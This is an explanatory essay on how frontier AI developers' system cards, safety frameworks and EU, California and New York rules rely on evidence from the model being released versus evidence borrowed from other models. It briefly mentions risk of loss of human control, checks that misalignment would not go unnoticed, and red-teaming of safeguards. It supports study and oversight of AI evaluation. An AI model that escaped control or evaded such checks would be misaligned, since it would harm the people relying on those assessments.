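# Model-specific and borrowed evidence in frontier AI risk assessments

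## What counts as evidence about the model being released?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before a company releases one, it has to judge whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into well-defended computers, and whether the model itself might escape human control. The leading developers publish documents arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of their evidence is model-specific, meaning that it comes from testing or monitoring the model the company is about to release. The rest is borrowed from other models, such as an older one or a competitor's, or from sources that concern no model at all, such as studies of past attacks. Some questions about risk can be answered only with borrowed evidence, so using it is not a fault in itself. Whether a borrowed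 source is good enough depends on the claim it has to support.

### Releases and their documents

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm: refusals trained into the model, filters on what users type and what the model answers, monitoring, or limits on access. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to anyone, while Mythos has looser ones and organisations have to apply to use it.

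Customers get only one of many versions of a model. Developers save snapshots during training, and Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, for testing. Each exact version is a build, and two builds of one model can behave quite differently.

The public learns about a release mainly from the system card (some companies call it a model card), in which the developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than two hundred pages long. A safety framework underlies the card and sets out the company's standing policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what follows from the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

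Europe has added a third document. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The public may see only a summary.

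Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. The system card for a new model then explains whether and how that model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. This avoids much repetition, and it means that part of the case for each new Claude model rests on work Anthropic did before writing the card.

### From thresholds to claims

Most risk claims are based on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives a typical example, which is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction.

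Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The company is less sure about CB-1, and treats the model as having crossed that threshold.

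A developer can also concede that a model is dangerous and still argue for releasing it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, having rated its earlier models no higher than "High". On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rated that model Critical outright, so the argument for releasing it had to rest on stronger protections.

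Getting from a test score to a claim of this sort always takes judgement. Developers can prepare for that judgement by setting alert thresholds, which are lower marks that warn that a capability threshold may be near. Anthropic's marks for "notable" performance in biology tests serve roughly this purpose. The mark is 0.80 on two long virology tasks that require the model to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Those scores make it hard to argue that the model has not reached CB-1, but they do not prove that it has.

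Without such a mark, even a good test can be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the later Mythos 5.2, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Testing the right model gives a claim only limited support if nobody can name a result that would have refuted it.

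Thresholds concern what a model is able to do, while other claims concern its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several claims about propensities, including that severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, aims at odds with the developer's, across the whole of a model's behaviour) is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports this claim with borrowed evidence from its earlier models and from training processes that it deliberately designed to go wrong. It also cites model-specific evidence, namely how it trained the models under assessment and what its alignment tests of them found. Readers can tell the two kinds of evidence apart here, though this is not always possible.

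### Five classes of evidence

Evidence in release documents falls into five classes, according to how far its source lies from the model being released.

The most direct evidence comes from the build being released. Anthropic ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1. One was a challenge from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics to model and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic could compare the model's results with those of 57 people who had taken the same challenge.

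Evidence can also come from another build of the same model. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. In its summary, METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and identifies the build as a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" elsewhere. METR's observations cannot reflect any changes Anthropic made to the model after that date.

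However, an earlier build is sometimes better to test. Evaluators want to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, but a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. Anthropic therefore took several of its CB-1 scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and the outside experts who probed the model for dangerous help generally used such a snapshot too. According to the card's summary of findings, all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot. But the later account of methods includes the earlier one, so a reader who stopped at the summary would misclassify those scores. For risk assessment, the EU Code's definition of "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including those with few or no safeguards.

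Evidence from another model by the same developer is less direct. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) supports the company's judgement on biological weapons partly by comparing the two models. Across the tests, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 but borrowed its earlier verdict on what such results mean. Borrowing of this kind can also support a more cautious judgement. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities largely because the model is generally more capable than predecessors the company had already treated that way.

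Evidence from another developer's model is even less direct, because a company rarely knows in detail how a competitor trained or tested its model. When Anthropic compares its models' scores with competitors', it generally takes the competitors' figures from their publications or from public leaderboards. These figures matter most in arguments about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

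The most distant class is what the EU Code calls model-independent information. The Code uses this term for research, data and other material that is "not tied to a specific model" but helps developers assess and reduce large-scale risks from several models. Examples include a database of past incidents and an interview with a virologist about why amateurs fail. The Code's list of ways to gather such information includes market analyses of what other models can do, so the boundary with the previous class is not sharp. A trend across the whole market is fairly independent of any one model, but a single rival's test score belongs with evidence from other developers' models, whatever heading it appears under.

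These classes apply to individual pieces of evidence rather than whole documents, because a single assessment usually draws on several of them. METR (2026) discloses that its preliminary look at Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic about that model and others, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge of trends and earlier models. METR also ran a small number of its own tests, with ten business days of access.

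### Splitting a claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its new model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. That sounds like a single fact about the model, but it rests on several premises:

1. The attacker is a person or small group with basic scientific training and modest means.
2. Certain steps on the way to a weapon defeat such people, and there is no easy way round them.
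3. The model does not give enough help at those steps to get them through.
4. Where the model could give that help, its safeguards keep the attacker from getting it.

The claim depends on the premises about the attacker and the hard steps, and on at least one of the other two premises, that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards block access to it.

Testing the model cannot establish the premise about the attacker, because it doesn't show how many people with a biology degree want to cause a massacre or what equipment they own. Developers get this information from history and experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they work with specialists to write risk scenarios, which describe how a threat could turn into severe harm, and they usually draw on historical data and expert analysis of what models may soon be able to do.

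The premise about hard steps is much the same. In the Forum's example, if experts believe that novices fail because they cannot do the laboratory work, evaluators should test whether the model enables novices to do it. But the test assumes the experts' belief and does not confirm it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, a paper on the hidden assumptions of AI testing, say that success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If the weapon can be made without that laboratory work, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this assumption for human attackers, given enough expertise, but see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might find methods that no human would think of.

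Testing can still provide evidence about this premise in two ways. Open-ended trials may reveal a route that the experts missed, which would refute the premise, though finding no such route would not establish it. An uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't, shows where unaided novices get stuck. This second finding comes from the group that never used the model, so it is model-independent information even though it comes from a model test.

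The premise about ability, by contrast, needs evidence from the model itself. History and expert opinion can show which steps matter, but not how a new model performs at them. A published study in which novices gained nothing from a chatbot is evidence about that chatbot, not about the model being released. Even the Forum's least demanding method, comparing a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe, requires running the new model on the benchmarks.

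The results for Mythos 5.1 made this premise hard to assert. The model passed the mark on both long virology tasks and scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order and then assemble into a virus, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities may cross CB-1, so it does not claim that the model is unable to help a novice. It argues instead that filters, access controls and other protections keep the risk low, though not negligible. This argument depends almost entirely on the premise about safeguards.

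Evaluators also need to test that premise, using a different build. A helpful-only snapshot is good for measuring ability, but it has no safeguards, so it can't show whether safeguards hold. Evaluators have to attack the version that customers will use, with its filters switched on. Fable 5.1 was released with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so readers know what kind of protection is in place, but not how well it works on the new model. Evaluators can also draw on outside knowledge by trying tricks that attackers have used against other models.

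A risk assessment therefore needs borrowed evidence to describe the danger and connect test scores to real attacks, and it needs tests to establish whether the model adds to that danger. An assessment is flawed if it uses a borrowed source where a test of the model is needed. For example, a biology chapter might cite good research on who attempts biological attacks and why laboratory work defeats them, then conclude that the new model gives novices no material help. Even if every citation were sound, the chapter would contain no evidence about what this model can do, and the developer could reuse it unchanged for its next model.

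## How often do risk documents borrow their evidence?

No one appears to have published a study of what share of the claims in frontier risk documents rest on borrowed evidence. Researchers could easily tally one family of model cards, such as those for Google's Gemini Flash models. For an industry-wide figure, they would have to go through many documents claim by claim and trace each piece of evidence to its source.

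They have instead measured several things related to borrowing. These measurements help show where borrowing occurs and why it is hard to see, but none of the percentages is a rate of borrowing.

### How fully developers describe their tests

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Under STREAM, a report should explain what threat the test relates to, which version of the model the developer tested, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and how well human experts do on the test. It should also state what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

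Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report did everything STREAM recommends. Another eight were met only in part, and no report met the remaining seven even in part. Among other things, all three reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and any concrete statement of what would have falsified their conclusions.

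Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and the write-ups of single tests did worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The criteria assess how a developer describes its tests of the new model, so a low score doesn't show that the developer borrowed evidence. A report can even lose points for borrowing too little. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had answered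 a harder version of the test. Even so, the results look more worrying when the expert scores, which are borrowed evidence, are included.

The o3 report shows how a comparison with an older model can mislead. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in the format OpenAI used, where the model picks a single right answer. In the harder format that the test's makers later recommended, where the model has to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who applied a verdict on o1 to o3 because of the equal scores would have missed a real improvement.

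Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. The version of STREAM they used also doesn't cover uplift studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from a model.

A much larger audit suggests that borrowing scores from other organisations is risky. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, on benchmarks of all kinds. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. Organisations rarely reported the same measure, but where they did, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups of results. A developer that copies a competitor's score from a leaderboard may therefore get a different number from the one it would have measured itself.

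### Which build the results come from

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether the safety documents of nine companies that sell access to their models name the build each company tested. They looked for an identifier for one fixed version that customers can also request by name. Only Anthropic met this standard, and only in part.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for evolving product lines. Customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but they can't tell from the card whether OpenAI tested that version. Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score helps avoid underestimating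 the model, but that score may come from a build that no customer can use.

When the identifier is missing, as it is for most companies, readers of public cards cannot reliably separate results for the released build from results for an earlier one. A count of borrowed evidence would have to combine the two or guess which is which. A missing identifier does not show that OpenAI or any other company borrowed evidence, since they may well have tested exactly what they released.

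The same scorecard contains some evidence against wholesale borrowing. Seven of the nine companies publish quantitative safety results, and six document substantial re-evaluation for major releases. Abraham and Bucknall relied on one scorer, though a second researcher audited the evidence, so a few judgements may be debatable. A company that tests its new model thoroughly can also base an important claim on evidence from an older one.

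### Copied risk sections

The clearest evidence of copying comes from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,181 model cards from a July 2024 snapshot and found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or related subjects in 64,116 of them. About 85% of these cards (54,448) contained no substantive information about risk. In 52,983 of those, the developer had left the default template in place. Others only referred the reader to a related model's card.

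Of the 9,668 cards with real content in their risk sections, only 2,672 remained after Rao and colleagues removed duplicates, so roughly seven in ten were extra copies. Rao and colleagues suspect that many developers adapt a well-known model and keep its risk section. This can be reasonable, because the adapted model probably inherits many of the original's weaknesses. But adapting a model can also change how it behaves, and a copied section cannot show whether it has. Some of the original text was also too vague to be useful, such as a warning that the model "makes mistakes".

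The 85% figure can't be applied to frontier developers, because most models on Hugging Face are nowhere near the frontier and the snapshot is more than two years old. Blank templates also contain no evidence, so they don't count as borrowing it. The finding about incentives still seems relevant, since a developer who builds on an existing model already has a risk section to hand and may see little reason to write another.

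*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. Counting headings would not reveal copying, though, because the text under a heading could be a template, a copied paragraph or a new test result.

### The general evidence in safety frameworks

Some borrowed evidence appears in safety frameworks before it reaches any card. A developer can set out its risk scenarios in a framework, and these may then apply to many models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria that they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. For risk identification, which covers known risks, new risks and how a risk could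 turn into harm, the median was 16% and the best score was OpenAI's 32%.

Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. For instance, Meta describes an AI system that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and xAI lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. Most also committed to little or no monitoring of outside conditions that affect risk, such as attackers' capabilities. Google DeepMind scored highest on that criterion, with 50%, because its framework refers to using model-independent information.

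The frameworks therefore seem to contain too little general evidence. This weakens any later claim that depends on such evidence, however carefully the developer tests its model.

Stelling and colleagues did not score system cards, because the cards vary too much in depth to score consistently. A company may therefore have received no credit for a good scenario that it published in a card or kept private. The scores also reflect written commitments, which companies do not always keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. The scoring standard is also demanding, since a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still score only 54%.

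### Whether the results support the conclusions

In 2025, critics complained that the leading companies' evaluation reports gave plenty of results for new models but mostly did not explain why those results meant the models were safe enough, a problem largely separate from borrowing. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet concluded that its models were only on the verge of giving novices meaningful help. It did not explain what threshold it had used. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help consistently with the key stages of making a weapon, but did not state what score would have changed that judgment.

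In its argument about Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, so the comparison could not show that Sonnet 4 lacked them.

The critics also suspected that poor elicitation made models look weaker than they were. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, one score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's own result on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed the model several attempts at each task. These cases were hand-picked, so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

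Reed and colleagues' comparison supports the main complaint, since none of the three reports they compared stated what would have falsified its conclusions. They also partly defend the companies, noting that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, that OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, and that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of committing to a formula. The companies' safety teams had a chance to dispute Reed and colleagues' scores before publication, but no company seems to have published a direct reply to the wider criticism.

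A report with no borrowed evidence can still fail to support its conclusion. Often the missing part was evidence linking a test score to a real danger, and that evidence usually has to come from somewhere other than the model.

By late 2026, developers were conceding more, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, so they had fewer high scores to explain away. But Mowshowitz's question about the higher biological threshold raised much the same objection that critics had made in 2025.

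Outside reviewers have also gained better access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. The effect of new transparency laws in places such as the EU and California is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that, at the start of the year, it was too early to assess in any detail how they had affected risk management.

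### Why the answer depends on the unit of counting

Measuring borrowing directly requires deciding what counts as a claim. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) found 74 claims in a single card, counting statements about what the system can or cannot do and about threats that OpenAI had mitigated. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition that included any property of the model, but looked only at passages on self-harm, violent content and bias in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their software picked out 178 candidate statements, of which three researchers kept 56.

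The rules for which statements to keep could easily affect a count of borrowing. Moshood and colleagues kept statements about how a developer trained its model, but dropped those that mainly described an evaluation method or a policy. If a developer writes that its new model has the same safeguards as the last one, one coder might count this as a property of the model, while another might leave it out as a description of policy.

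The coders would also need a rule for mixed evidence. Khuu and colleagues inferred 22 safety requirements from the claims in the GPT-5 card, and at least six of these compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for example on how often it makes things up. Such a comparison needs results from both models. It counts as borrowed if the rule covers any use of another model's results, but not if the rule requires that the new model's own results be missing. Claims about biological weapons are usually mixed too, since developers have to rely on outside sources for their premises about attackers.

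Old documents raise a similar difficulty because they may no longer be accurate. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores the company's openness about its training data, including the instructions it gives to people who produce that data. Anthropic had published such instructions in past research, but the report gave no credit for them because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them. A more lenient scorer could have accepted the old research as evidence of current practice.

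Claims also differ in importance. A claim is decisive if the developer could not justify the release without it. The table describes an invented system card with 25 claims, each based on either tests of the new model or borrowed evidence.

| Part of the invented card | All claims | Borrowed | Decisive claims | Decisive and borrowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General abilities | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
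| Everyday behaviour | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Biological weapons | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **25** | **5** | **5** | **4** |

The card borrows evidence for 5 of its 25 claims (20%), but for 4 of its 5 decisive claims (80%). A researcher who recorded only whether each document contained any borrowed evidence would mark "yes" for this card and almost every other.

The 80% figure is more useful for judging the release, because the model could be unsafe even if every claim about its general abilities were true. It is harder to obtain, because a coder has to reconstruct the developer's argument to decide which claims are decisive, and two careful coders may disagree. Counting every claim equally avoids that problem but gives the most weight to whatever the developer writes most about. In the GPT-5 card, for example, 29 of the 74 claims supported a single requirement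 about chemical and biological capabilities.

The answer also depends on which documents a study samples. The GPT-5 card is about 60 pages long, while the one for GPT-5.1 is five. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safety mitigations as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the same of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) again describes the approach as "similar to previous models in this series", although OpenAI added protections against cyberattacks that build on those for GPT-5.3 Codex. A study that sampled only the GPT-5 card would miss all of these references to earlier models.

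Of eight recent publications listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, three are addenda to earlier cards and a fourth is an update. A short addendum may be adequate if little has changed. A count of documents that borrow evidence would have to distinguish reusing old test results from keeping the same safeguards, since a company can keep its filters and still test them on the new model.

Public cards give only part of the record, because Model Reports can stay largely confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. A developer might have tested its model thoroughly but left the details out of the card for security reasons, so that it appears to rely more on borrowed evidence than it does.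 Another might fill its card with new scores but explain only in a confidential report that its decisive judgement came from an older model. A count based on public cards could therefore be too high or too low, and only someone with access to both kinds of document could find out which.

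## What do the rules let a developer borrow?

The EU Code lets a developer draw on any amount of background research, but the developer must also test the new model. The Code waives some duties for a model that appears no more dangerous than one already assessed. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their Model Reports unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise, so the Office can compare a public card with the confidential report behind it. California and New York require much less. Their laws make large developers publish a summary of each risk assessment, but leave the choice of evidence to the developer's own framework.

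### Background research and testing in the EU Code

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They must also look for others, and under Measure 2.1 this includes borrowing evidence from model-independent information, past incidents, and what they know about "similar models". A similar model is one the developer assumes to have much the same capabilities and propensities. Public information is enough to support that assumption, so a competitor's model can count.

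Once signatories have identified a risk, they have to analyse it using both kinds of evidence. Measure 3.1 requires them to gather model-independent information, and Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the model itself. These are two of five separate requirements. The others are modelling how the harm could come about, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. A developer therefore can't skip either the literature review or the testing because it has done the other.

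The Code requires the background research to inform the design of the tests, as in the Frontier Model Forum's example about laboratory work. It also requires some open-ended testing to catch behaviour that nobody predicted.

The more a developer's case depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test whether it works, including against people trying to get round it. This requirement also covers filters carried over from an older model.

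Appendix 3 suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR's preliminary look at Mythos 5.1 lasted ten. The shorter period doesn't show a breach, because the 20 days are an example, not a required minimum, and Anthropic may rely on other evaluators to meet this part of the Code.

Developers have to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but under Measure 1.2 they don't have to repeat parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate. This covers only earlier assessments of the same model, and the safety chapter doesn't explain when an updated version becomes a new model. OpenAI can reuse whatever still applies from GPT-5's assessments if GPT-5.1 is a version of GPT-5, but it needs either new evidence or the exception in Appendix 2 if GPT-5.1 is a new model.

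Developers sometimes have to borrow unfavourable evidence. Signatories must update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument. One of the Code's examples is a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", so an accident at one company could oblige another to revisit its own assessment. Other examples include further training, new tools, changes in how people use the model, and better test methods. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

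### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.3 requires a Model Report to include all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The report must also describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and how the scores compare across versions of the model and, where applicable, with those of human experts. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

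The samples make it harder to fill a report with generic text, because someone must have run the test on some model to produce them. But they can't confirm the score. If a model gave dangerous help in 5% of its answers, five random samples would miss this about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The samples mainly let the Office see what the test was like and whether the scoring was sensible.

The Code requires developers to include the samples and elicitation details that Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports, but only in the version for the AI Office. The public summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and developers must publish it only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

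Measure 7.2 addresses another gap that Reed and colleagues found. It requires developers to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that borrows a verdict from an older model would at least have to explain what could invalidate it, though this isn't quite the same as naming a test score that would have changed the decision.

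If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late and send an interim report in the meantime. The interim report has to contain the justification and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results. The Office may therefore have the justification for up to three weeks before it sees the supporting evidence.

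A report can also refer to other documents that the Office already has, and one report can cover several models if the assessment of one "cannot be understood without reference to the other model(s)". A joint report might suit a large model and a smaller one trained from it. It avoids repetition, but a reader would have to check which results belong to which model, since the chapter makes no exception to Measure 7.3 for joint reports.

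### The exception for similar models

Appendix 2 of the Code allows a developer to make a reference-model argument, which is that a new model is acceptable because an assessed model at least as capable was found acceptable. The developer makes this argument separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. The comparison is between individual model versions, not whole families.

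To serve as a "safe reference model", the older model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

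The European Commission dates the Code's publication to 10 July 2025. Models already on sale by then can serve as references without having gone through the Code's process. They include o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose public reports had the gaps that Reed and colleagues described. The third condition still applies to them, so a developer can't ignore evidence that an old model was unsafe. By late 2026, these older references probably matter most for small, cheap models, because new frontier models would score well above anything from early 2025.

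The condition about knowledge mostly rules out competitors' models. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about any other model if it has everything needed to do the full assessment itself, including the parameters (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). A competitor's published scores would provide far less than that.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own to count as "similarly safe or safer":

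1. After looking for risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario for the new model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", meaning quick tests. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, in design or safeguards for example, could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

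This exception still requires model-specific evidence, because the developer has to run the benchmarks on the new model. The developer borrows the judgement that a model with such scores is acceptable. The word "all" and the requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks both matter, because o3's improvement over o1 in virology showed up only in the harder test format.

Developers must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code doesn't specify how wide, and the margin is partly at odds with the benchmark condition, which allows a tie. If the reference model scores 60%, the new model scores 59%, and either score could be off by three points, the new model meets the literal condition but may be the more capable of the two. A cautious developer would want a clear gap before relying on the comparison, but a less cautious one could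 point out that the benchmark condition doesn't require one.

A developer might also try a series of comparisons, each between a new model and a slightly less capable predecessor. Appendix 2 seems to prevent this, though not explicitly. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and the appendix elsewhere treats a model that relied on the exception as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. On that reading, the reference model in every comparison must either have been fully assessed or have been on sale before the Code.

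A model that qualifies frees its developer from several duties:

| Duty | Normal rule in the Code | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Qualified outsiders test the model, unless the developer searches properly and cannot find any | No duty |
| Access after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market and the matching version with the fewest safeguards | No duty |
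| Six-monthly updates | The developer updates the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months | No duty, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary | The developer publishes a summary of the Model Report where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | No duty |

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker gave the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, he said, it has "very few specific things to do" for them. The Code itself is stricter, because the developer still has to identify risks, carry out its own evaluations and send the AI Office a Model Report justifying how both models meet their conditions. But the Code also tells developers to keep their work proportionate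 to the risk, and many would probably take this as permission to run little more than quick benchmarks.

The exemption from publishing a summary makes this kind of borrowing harder for outsiders to check. A company can explain to the AI Office that its new model is as safe as an older one, and the public may never see the explanation.

If the older model later loses its status as a reference, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks were unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete every part of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time to keep selling a new model after the argument for it has failed. Other parts of the Code may require faster action. The developer has to update its Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time" once something materially undermines its justification, and can keep selling the model only if it judges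 the risks acceptable.

The Code also exempts developers from its security commitment, which is about protecting a model from theft, if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. Here the comparison can be with a competitor's model, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one that is already free.

### What California and New York require

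California's SB 53, whose main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

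The risk has to be "from the frontier model", but the evidence doesn't have to come from tests of that model. The section doesn't mention test scores, samples or reference models. Developers assess risk under their own frameworks, which must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. A company could therefore write that it considers a small model acceptable because it is less capable than one the company assessed in May. If its framework allows this kind of argument, the summary would probably be enough.

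Two rules limit this freedom. Large developers have to comply with the framework they publish, so a company that promises to test every new model can't quietly use an older one's results instead. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would risk breaking this second rule by presenting an old model's score as the new model's, but not by openly saying where the score came from, even if the argument built on it were weak.

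New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole text and added a transparency report requirement that mirrors California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

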